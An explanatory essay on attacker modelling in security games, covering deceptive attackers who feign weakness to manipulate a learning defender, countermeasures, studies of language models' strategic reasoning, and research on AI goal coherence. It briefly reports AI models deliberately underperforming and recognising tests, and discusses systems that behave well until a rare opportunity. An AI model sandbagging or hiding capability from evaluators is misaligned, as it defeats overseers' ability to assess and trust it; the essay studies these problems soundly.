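Defenders of a park or port may update their model of the attacker many times. Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, simulated a defender who refits the model and changes the coverage at every step. The perfectly rational attacker plans all the attacks in advance, weighing what each bad choice loses now against what it gains later. In games with 12 targets and four steps, this attacker's payoff averaged 1.03 per step, compared with 0.03 for an honest attacker.

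These figures assume that the attacker knows which model the defender is fitting. When the attacker planned for ordinary quantal response, the average fell to 0.41 if the defender used SUQR and to 0.20 if the defender used SHARP, which includes attackers' past successes and failures. In the 12-target games, an attacker who planned for SHARP but faced a defender using ordinary quantal response did worse than an honest attacker. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore seems worthwhile, although in most cases it only reduced the attacker's advantage.

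The gain per step was also smaller over eight steps than over four. The attacker gives up some payoff at every step it pretends, and later attacks change the estimate less because it already draws on many earlier ones.

### One deceiver among many honest attackers

Rangers usually can't tell which poacher set which snare, so they fit one model to all of them. This gives a single deceiver some influence over the patrols that every poacher faces. In the two-target example, suppose the coverage of A is 0.8 and the record contains a hundred attacks. Ninety come from honest attackers with a λ of 0.5, who hit A 31% of the time. If the other ten come from a capable attacker who always chooses the better target, B, the estimate of λ is 0.59. If that attacker instead hits A all ten times, the estimate falls to 0.31.

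This wouldn't be worth the trouble here, because it raises the best coverage of A only from 0.71 to 0.76. A deceiver who made half of the attacks could bring the estimate of λ down to 0.1, and the coverage up to 0.95, by attacking A about 61% of the time. The deceiver has to choose even worse than an attacker who really had that λ, because the other attackers choose better.

*Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2021) simulates games with 40 targets in which a deceptive attacker misleads the defender during data collection, then attacks the best target once the new coverage is in place. The deceiver drove the estimated λ down to very low values and earned much more than an honest attacker in the same position. It did best when the other attackers were close to random, because their attacks then did little to pull the estimate back up.

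Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, try to undo the distortion. For any true λ the honest attackers might have, the defender can calculate the false estimate a deceiver would aim for. A higher true λ never leads to a lower false estimate, so the defender can work backwards from the estimate to a range of possible true values. The defender then chooses the coverage with the best worst case over this range, while also planning for one attacker who makes no mistakes.

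In their simulations, the defender did significantly better with this method than by trusting the estimate. The deceiver even earned less as their share of the attacks grew, because the defender then planned more for a perfect attacker. That result depends on the defender knowing the share, but rangers who can't tell poachers apart would have to guess it. Butler and colleagues describe their defender as a level-2 player in a cognitive hierarchy, who expects the deceiver to plan against a naive defender. A deceiver who expected this correction could plan around it.

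### Rules that take away the reason to pretend

The defender can make a pretence unprofitable instead of trying to detect it. To do this, the defender commits in advance to a rule for how coverage will depend on what the attacks seem to show. The attacker can then work out what each pretence would lead to.

A very small change in how the defender guards the targets can defeat a particular pretence. In the chemical store example, the attacker who pretends to value the targets at 6 and 12 benefits only because A and B then look equally attractive. Suppose the defender responds to those apparent values by guarding A 34% of the time instead of one third. An attacker who really held them would now prefer B, so the pretender has to attack B to keep up the pretence. Attacking B is really worth only 1.36 to the pretender, about half of what they would gain by being honest. If the attacker does value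 the targets at 6 and 12, the change raises the defender's loss only from 4 to 4.08.

Gan, Xu and colleagues, in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give a similar example with two equally likely kinds of poacher. If the poachers are honest, the defender's average payoff is 0.25. If the first kind imitates the second, it falls to 0. A tiny adjustment to the patrols meant for the second kind removes the first kind's incentive to imitate it and raises the average to 0.2475.

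Blocking one pretence may leave others open, so the defender needs a rule that covers them all. Gan, Xu and colleagues show that finding even a roughly optimal rule is intractable in Stackelberg games in general. Security games are easier, and *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* gives a fast method for any finite list of possible attackers. Gan and colleagues tested it on random games. When the list contained only randomly generated attackers, a defender who ignored deception lost very little. That defender did much worse when they added an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other attackers could then imitate it. The best rule sometimes recovered nearly everything the defender would have got against honest attackers.

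The same approach works when the attacker fakes λ instead of payoffs, and the rule then needs only two coverages, one for estimates of λ up to a limit and one for estimates above it. The attacker earns more from any fixed coverage by choosing more precisely, so among the values up to the limit, the attacker will imitate the highest. The defender sets the limit at the λ that would suit the defender best, and responds to any higher estimate with the coverage that hurts a capable attacker most, so the attacker has no reason to go above the limit.

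In some games the two outputs are the same. In the example where the defender could lose 100 at target 2, the best rule is to guard target 1 whatever the estimate of λ. The attacker then gains nothing by pretending, and the defender gets 10 again instead of −9.5. In the simulations from *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, attackers who faced a rule of this general kind almost stopped pretending and imitated a λ close to 10, the highest value the simulation allowed.

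A rule like this works by not adapting to apparent weakness, so it does badly when the weakness is real. Against an attacker who really does choose at random, guarding target 1 gives the defender an average of −45, while adapting would give −9.5. The rule is better only if the defender thinks there is at least a 65% chance that the attacker is pretending. The defender must estimate that chance from something other than the attack record, because a perfect pretender and a genuinely weak attacker leave the same record.

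### Noticing that no explanation fits

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) ask how a player can detect exploitation by someone who reasons more deeply. In their main example, a sender and a receiver play twelve rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, the sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

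The receiver considers only three kinds of sender. Two are selfish and raise their offers after a refusal, so the receiver should refuse low offers from them. The third makes random offers, and since refusing doesn't affect later offers, the receiver should accept everything. A sender who can predict this reasoning opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would hardly ever make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and keeps accepting them even after the sender cuts them sharply. In the simulations, such senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

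The receiver goes wrong because it only asks which of the three explanations fits best. A random sender is equally likely to make any particular series of offers, so a run of low ones doesn't count against the explanation that the sender is random. But a random sender would make eleven offers in a row at or below 30% only about once in 68,000 games. Alon and colleagues therefore add an alarm that compares the other player's behaviour and the receiver's earnings with what the receiver's beliefs predict. When the two differ too much, the receiver stops relying on those beliefs and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing offers even when this reduces its own earnings. It can do this without understanding the trick. The threat of refusal also discourages the sender from trying the trick, and the simulations produced more equal outcomes both in this game and in one where the players'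 interests were strictly opposed.

The method has limits, some of which Alon and colleagues discuss. A deeper reasoner who knows about the alarm can try to stay just below its threshold, though this leaves less room to exploit the receiver. If the alarm is too sensitive, the receiver will suspect deception even where there is none.

A defender who fits λ has a similar problem, because fitting always returns a value, even if none describes the attacks well. Testing the fit can expose a careless pretender, such as one who makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones, but not one who follows the logit rule exactly until the day of the strike.

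However, the defender can increase the payoff an attacker gives up by pretending to be weak. Suppose the defender in the two-target example adds an unguarded decoy that seems to be worth 20 to the attacker but whose loss wouldn't hurt the defender. With coverage of 0.95 at A, an attacker with a λ of 0.1 would still pass up the decoy about a quarter of the time. An attacker pretending to have that λ must do the same, and so gives up about 4.5 per round compared with playing well, up from 1.4 without the decoy. An attacker who takes the decoy every time reveals a much higher λ.

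Such a test gives clear evidence only when the attacker does well, because a weak attacker can keep choosing the best target only by luck. Poor choices are ambiguous, since a capable attacker can imitate a weak one for as long as they are willing to accept smaller gains. The same is true of tests of AI systems. OpenAI reported in 2025 that AI models had sometimes underperformed on purpose and had sometimes recognised that they were in a test. A low score from such a model sets only a lower limit on its competence.

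## Measuring the strategic competence of a language model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play any laboratory game whose rules fit into a written prompt. Language models are far easier to study than poachers, because an experimenter can ask for the same move hundreds of times, change a single payoff and read the reasoning the model writes before choosing. Several groups have fitted level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models to their choices. A reliable estimate of a language model's depth of reasoning or precision would help a defender decide how much weakness to plan for in an opponent.

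### Depth that changes with the game

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), 22 language models played 13 games, 30 times each. The researchers fitted a truncated quantal response equilibrium. Like quantal cognitive hierarchy, it combines noisy choice with levels that average τ, but a level-k player's precision is

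λ_k = γ × k,

so deeper players also choose more accurately. Jia and colleagues use τ as their measure of strategic reasoning, while γ adjusts for the effect of the game itself.

Estimates of τ for the same language model varied widely from game to game. GPT-o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, had a τ of 4.7 in one competitive game and 0.1 in one mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly conflict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had a τ of 0.1 in the same competitive game and 4.2 in a cooperative one. People's depth of reasoning also varies between games, but some of the models' estimates may not measure depth at all.

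In one game, six of the 22 language models had a τ of exactly 4.225. The fitting procedure probably produces this value when a model gives the same answer every time, in which case it reflects the model's consistency rather than the number of reasoning steps it took.

Low estimates are ambiguous too. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Every player from level 1 up therefore prefers to defect, while a level-0 player chooses at random and cooperates half the time. If a language model cooperates more than half the time, the closest fit is random choice, for example with a τ near zero. A model that cooperates because of its training, or because it expects the other player to cooperate, would therefore get the same low estimate as one that can't reason about the game.

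*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted both level-k and the Poisson cognitive hierarchy to six language models in 15 games. With plain instructions, the average level was between 0.4 and 1.3. The estimates depended heavily on the prompt, however. Under the cognitive hierarchy, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.61 steps with plain instructions, 1.15 with a record of earlier rounds, and 0.05 after it had discussed the game with another copy of the model acting as an adviser. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-4o's estimated depth of reasoning rose when the prompt described it as female and fell when the prompt described it as male.

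Liu and colleagues allowed for only four levels because adding a fifth hardly improved the fit. They took this to mean that four levels were enough to describe how language models reason, but the small improvement may instead be due to the games they used. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the 15 games, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 all defect, so no number of observations could show that a player had reasoned beyond level 1.

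### One level for each kind of game

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that a language model acquires a level for each type of game during training and then keeps it. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of Chinese models, on Nagel's guessing game. The largest answered 44.4 almost every time. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so it counts as two steps of reasoning if the player starts from 100, but less than a third of a step if the player starts from 50.

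A smaller version guessed about 0.9 when Teo stored its parameters in four bits each, about 44.5 with eight bits and 39.2 with sixteen. Its apparent depth, measured from 50, fell from almost ten steps to less than one because of the change in bits per parameter. Teo treats this as an artefact of compression, but an analyst who saw only the four-bit guess would have put this model among the deepest reasoners on record.

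Another setting, the temperature, controls how random a language model's output is. Raising it spread the guesses out around the model's usual answer but didn't produce the mixture of levels found in a group of people. A fitted λ would therefore depend partly on the temperature, which whoever runs the system can change.

Teo also used a game in which four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round. For language models of every size, they rose slightly on average. At all but one temperature setting, the largest model kept contributing at its usual rate even when the prompt made clear that it was the last round.

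These are small models by current standards. Teo notes that Affonso's *Large Language Models Converge on Competitive Rationality but Diverge on Cooperation* (2026), which covers 38 games, found that more capable models did defect in the last round. Larger models may therefore no longer have the weakness of holding one level throughout.

### Giving every depth its own answer

Many of these games can't reveal depth of reasoning because players at different levels make the same choice. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of two players who each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. Suppose there are ten items and a level-0 player claims seven. A level-1 player claims the remaining three, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of three, claims seven, just as the level-0 player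 does. The two-target example has the same problem.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore require a test to be distinguishable up to some depth K, meaning that if a(k) is the action of a level-k player, then a(0), a(1) and so on up to a(K) must all be different. In a game with a limited number of actions, this sequence must eventually repeat one, so K is finite.

They built a new game, Ring 11–20, to meet this condition. Five players sit in a ring and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. A player earns the number they pick, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A level-1 player expects both neighbours to pick 20 and so picks 17, which would earn 27. A level-2 player picks 14 and a level-3 player picks 11.

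Subtracting 3 again would give 8, which earns 18 with the bonus. But 18 is exactly 7 above 11 and earns 21, so level 4 jumps up to 18. The full sequence from level 0 to level 9 is

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

after which it returns to 20. A language model that noticed the first few steps and kept subtracting 3 would go wrong at level 4. Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three established games, in which the answer changes by the same amount at almost every level. Those three can't separate step-by-step reasoning from continuing a pattern.

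### Knowing the level or seeing the moves

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the right answer was always one level above the opponent's, from 1 to 10. In one version, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the prompt didn't mention levels, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. A computer generated these moves by quantal response, so they included some mistakes.

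The table gives the range across the four language models for the least noisy set of past moves. The last column is the score of a player who knew the exact probabilities behind those moves and chose the best reply. This score follows from the published payoffs.

| Game | Level known: exact depth | Level known: within one level | Moves only: exact depth | Moves only: ideal player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
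| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 95.5–99.5% | 80.5–90.5% | 80% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 95.5–100% | 10–18% | 10% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 89–94% | 0.5–2.5% | 0% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 81–98% | 55–66% | 44% |

When the prompt stated the opponent's level, the language models were at the right depth or one level away in more than 80% of trials in every game. In the other version, they had to infer the level from the opponent's moves, and Zhang and Sarkar conclude that this sharply reduces accuracy. The last column suggests another explanation for much of the drop. A move counts as correct only if it is the best reply to a level-k opponent's most likely move, and that reply often isn't the best one against an opponent who makes mistakes.

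In the all-pay auction, for example, two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize worth 12, and both pay their bids. A noisy level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63% of the time, 6 about 23% of the time, and usually more than 6 the rest of the time. The scoring treats 6 as the correct bid, which it would be if the opponent always bid 5. Against the actual mixture, a bid of 6 earns 3.0 on average and a bid of 7 earns 3.9.

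The best reply is one level above the expected answer at eight of the ten depths, so an ideal player would match the expected answer 10% of the time and come within one level of it 90% of the time. The four language models came within one level 77.5% to 89.5% of the time. In the Nash demand game, where two players claim shares of 20, the ideal reply never matches the expected one. These low scores are therefore poor evidence that the models misread their opponents, and may even show that the models allowed for noise. In Ring 11–20, the models matched the expected answer more often than an ideal player would, so they seem to have treated the opponent's most common move as certain.

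All four also scored higher when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. Zhang and Sarkar attribute this to thinking about the opponent's beliefs, but this comparison has the same problem, because the scoring rewards treating the opponent as someone who follows the level-k model exactly.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest exact scores when the prompt gave the opponent's level. It usually played one level too low against the deeper opponents. Each step of its written reasoning was correct, but there were too few steps. The shortfall began roughly where the prompt switched from describing the opponent in words to naming its level by number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of depth. When the prompt gave only the past moves, Sonnet scored about as well as the other models.

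The same language model could therefore play at level 2 or level 9, depending on a few words in the prompt about its opponent. As with people, its level depended on its beliefs about the other player as well as its ability, and here the prompt supplied those beliefs. A level fitted to a language model's choices in another game may likewise reflect what the prompt implied about the opponent, and it is not an upper limit on how deeply the system can reason. A defender who estimates a level of 1 from such a test could face the same system playing at level 5 once it has read about the defence.

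Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, suggest separately measuring a language model's beliefs about other players, its evaluation of the possible actions and its final choice. This would help distinguish a limit on the model's own reasoning from a belief that the opponent reasons poorly.

Some language models can also adjust their depth of reasoning without a description of the opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three computer opponents, which played at levels 0, 1 and 2. Letters replaced the names of the moves so that the words wouldn't influence its choices. GPT-5 adapted its depth to each opponent and did better than the 184 people who played the same game.

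Prompts mattered in this study as well. In a second game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Asking GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level. The same request raised the payoff of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Accurate prediction can't explain that gain, so a higher payoff doesn't always mean that a language model understands its opponent better.

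### Familiar games and altered ones

Language models are trained on text that includes decades of research on the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer to a test instead of working it out. Researchers call this problem contamination.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares performance on textbook games with performance on random payoff tables that have no names or stories attached. The main model tested was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that made no mistakes on the textbook games. For each random table, it had to propose a mixed strategy for each player. An answer counted as a success if the two players' combined gain from switching to best responses would be at most a fifth of the table's payoff range. The model had four attempts at each game, and only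 the best one counted.

| Method | 2 × 2 games | 3 × 3 games | 5 × 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Equal probability for every action | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Single action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The language model did much worse than the simple rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Showing it three solved examples first cut its success rate in 2 × 2 games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues conclude that it had been recalling answers to well-known games.

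Some of the failures had nothing to do with strategy. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave answers in the required format only 8% of the time, so its near-zero scores are weak evidence about its reasoning. The same caution applies to any low score on a task that requires a table of numbers in an exact format.

The last row of the table should worry a defender more. The training covered only 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games and took about four hours on a single processor, yet success in the unfamiliar 5 × 5 games rose from 2% to 61%. A language model that fails such a test today may need little further training to pass it. Nie and colleagues describe their study as deliberately narrow, and the study can't show how often larger models rely on memory.

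*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) alters the familiar games. Some versions change only the names of the actions, while others change the payoffs, for example by tripling what paper wins from rock in rock-paper-scissors. That shifts the best mix for both players from one third each to 60% scissors, 20% rock and 20% paper. Against a player who sticks to one third each, an opponent who always chooses paper gains two-thirds of a point per round on average.

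Many of the language models still stayed close to one third each. Changing the names did less damage, and the stronger models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained largely stable. Mistral Large, one of the weakest, became less consistent and slower to recognise its opponent's strategy. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and most versions of each game ran only five times. The study is therefore better evidence that contamination can distort a test than that current systems still fail this way.

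A defender could overestimate a language model's competence by testing it on a familiar game, or underestimate it by using an unfamiliar format that hides competence the model would show in an ordinary task.

### Generating new games for the newest models

One way to avoid contamination is to keep producing new games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) describe a program that generates two-player card games with betting, related to poker but with different rules each time. They used 50 of these games to run a tournament of more than 40,000 matches between twelve language models. In September 2026 they added three recent models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

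GPT-6 Astra came first, scoring 0.72 chips per game above the average competitor. The older GPT-5.4 followed at 0.64, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 0.63. Claude Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.45. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, came last at −2.56. The three newest models played fewer opponents than the others, so their positions are uncertain. The order of the top six remained unclear even in the eight hardest games.

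The researchers solved 27 of the games exactly. In these, the strongest language models came out about even against equilibrium play, while weaker ones lost to it. The strongest models therefore avoid serious mistakes, but another player might still be able to exploit them. The same is true of the attacker who tosses a coin, who does as well as a best responder against the minimax plan.

The overall ranking also predicted results in six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, better than a ranking of general capability did, so strategic skill carries over to some extent. But performance still varied from game to game. Excluding Llama, whose results were unusually poor, the variation in how particular models did in particular games was about two-thirds as large as the variation between models overall, though that estimate is rough.

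Information about the opponent also mattered here. In a separate test against fixed computer programs, revealing the program's strategy raised a language model's result by about 0.7 chips per game, roughly equal to GPT-6 Astra's lead over the average competitor. In the tournament, each match was a single deal and the players had no memory of earlier matches, so they had little chance to learn how an opponent played. An attacker who can study a defence for weeks may do better than these scores suggest. Every language model was also instructed to win as many chips as possible, so the results don't show what it would try to achieve without that instruction.

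## Measuring whether a learned system pursues stable goals

Scores for strategic depth measure how well a system pursues a goal someone gave it, but not what it pursues otherwise. Quantal response assumes that an attacker responds noisily to fixed payoffs, but a learned system may not have fixed payoffs. Neither approach measures goal coherence, the degree to which a system's actions across situations serve one stable set of goals.

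### Three systems with the same record

In the two-target example, suppose the guard is at A 80% of the time and three systems each aim 31% of their attacks at A. The first is a noisy attacker with a λ of 0.5 that values A at 8 and B at 4 in every situation. The second never makes mistakes, but its goal changes with the context. Its only goal is to attack A in 31% of situations, perhaps those where its instructions mention a deadline, and to attack B in the rest. The third has no goal, and an accident of training makes it attack A 31% of the time wherever the guard is.

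The defender loses 2.70 per attack to each of them. Most attacks fall on B, so the defender then guards B 95% of the time.

| System | Attacks on A before the move | Average loss before | Attacks on A after the move | Average loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, noisy choice | 31% | 2.70 | 98% | 7.42 |
| Goal changes with context | 31% | 2.70 | 31% | 2.49 |
| No goal | 31% | 2.70 | 31% | 2.49 |

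The move helps slightly against two of the systems but greatly increases the loss against the noisy one. A defender who can recognise the contexts does far better against the system with changing goals, since guarding its current target 95% of the time cuts the loss to 0.26. Knowing the context doesn't help against the system with no goal.

To tell the three apart, an analyst would have to vary the incentives and the context separately and see which one changes the attacks. Most published measurements do only part of this.

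### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the usual fear of a misaligned superintelligence assumes it would be "supercoherent", meaning that everything it did would serve one goal. It might instead be a hot mess, as people often are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task about 30 times and split its error into two parts:

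Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

In the coding version, if a model's code passes a test in a share p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p. A test that the code fails in all 30 runs scores 0, meaning the error is all bias, and a test that it fails in 3 of the 30 scores 0.9.

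Hägele and colleagues applied such measures to models' performance on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 tasks that involved repairing real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind current systems.

On every task, errors were less consistent where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, but almost the same accuracy. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because on some questions short arguments may support only one answer while long arguments can support several.

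Among Qwen3 models, the errors of larger models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but about as consistent or less so on the hardest questions, though the trend there was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

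### Objections to the score

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that the definition has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. It counts a system that almost never errs as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, and a broken system that gives the same answer to everything as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that the paper emphasised the wrong results on size, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. A small model may always fail a hard task because it lacks the ability, not because it has a different goal. The coding score has this problem, since it counts a test failed 30 times out of 30 as bias whatever the reason.

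One commenter noted that the best strategy is often random. An attacker who can't observe the guard does best by choosing randomly between A and B, and the score would count this deliberate variation as inconsistency. Another called the result on difficulty trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes. That objection doesn't hold for the coding score, which can never exceed the average pass rate. Harder tasks lower that rate, so error-incoherence doesn't have to rise with difficulty.

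Members of the research team replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that they had studied only whether errors agree across repeated attempts. They changed the term to "error-incoherence" and revised the blog post by Hägele and colleagues, which now says that error-incoherence has an "inconsistent relationship" with intelligence. They stood by the result on reasoning length. They also argued that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. This is true only if the tests include the situations in which the system would act on that goal. A system that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises would pass tests that omit that opportunity.

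Measuring error-incoherence in one fixed context can also mislead, as the three attackers show. Suppose the correct action is not to attack, and an analyst runs each system many times in that context. The system with changing goals picks the same target every time, so its error-incoherence is zero, while the other two vary from run to run. The score would therefore rate the system with the least stable goals as the most coherent, and it wouldn't separate a noisy attacker from an aimless one. The multiple-choice experiments did vary the worked examples in the prompt, but those are a small part of what can change between situations.

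### Preferences from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable goals more directly. They asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, drawing on 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

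Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is closely related to the probit version of quantal response. A good fit means that one set of payoffs, plus noise, can account for a model's answers.

The fit improved as models got larger. Larger models' preferences were also more transitive, meaning that they less often formed a cycle in which x is preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

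These results don't necessarily contradict the hot mess account, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues counted. A system could also rank outcomes consistently but act incoherently during a long task.

The bigger doubt is whether a ranking of one-line descriptions amounts to a goal. Wording alone can change such answers a great deal. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), rewording the question about diverting a runaway trolley made GPT-4o give the utilitarian answer 99% to 100% of the time.

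Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers a clean river to a new library should also prefer an even cleaner river to the same library. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, added weaker and stronger versions of each for a total of seven, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved.

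| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size in this model family, and letting a model reason helped more than making it larger. The test is strict. One small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, so a system with stable preferences and a little noise could fail. Setting the temperature to zero limited this risk.

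### From preferences to action

A language model's choice between task descriptions has no consequences for the model if it doesn't then have to do the task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models had clear preferences. They picked the shorter version of a tedious task more often than the shorter version of a creative one, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear.

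More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the weaker models, however, strongly favoured either the first or the second option. Without these models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for a set of professional tasks. With 13 models, the correlation for professional tasks is too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, since a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. The cause matters to a defender, though, because a habit of choosing the first option is easy to predict and exploit.

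Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first estimated seven models' utilities, which predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know the outcome compared the entries.

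| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could clearly write better or worse, and they did write worse for a harmful cause, so they weren't simply ignoring the sponsor. But in three of the four groups of outcomes, even the less preferred option saved lives, though of a different nationality, religion or species. A model might rank such outcomes consistently and still consider all of them worth full effort. The experiment is good evidence that a utility fitted to forced choices needs checking before it is used to predict other behaviour, but it doesn't rule out goals that matter more to the system than these did.

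### Why behaviour can't settle the question

Better experiments would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that there is a limit. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π,

where π is what the agent does in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner makes the equation true. So even an observer who could predict the agent perfectly couldn't work out what it wants without assuming something about how it plans.

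Take an attacker who always hits B when the guard is at A 80% of the time. It may want to cause damage and choose well. It may want to prevent damage and choose as badly as possible. Or it may want nothing and follow a fixed rule. The logit rule has the same ambiguity, because

exp(λU) = exp((−λ)(−U)).

Reversing the signs of both the payoffs and λ leaves every attack probability unchanged at every level of coverage. We therefore can't tell from these probabilities alone whether an attacker wants something or its opposite. This is in addition to the familiar difficulty of separating λ from the size of the payoffs, which prevents us from telling how strongly the attacker wants it.

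Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The reversed explanation is almost exactly as short as the original, since it needs little more than two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are also very short, such as a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour, or a perfect planner whose only goal is to do whatever the agent does. A few extra instructions can turn a sensible explanation into one of these, so they are never much longer than the sensible one.

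Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. Goals and biases may instead be the most compact way to describe what people do. Even then, the sensible explanation would be at most a few instructions shorter, and its mirror image would be almost the same length.

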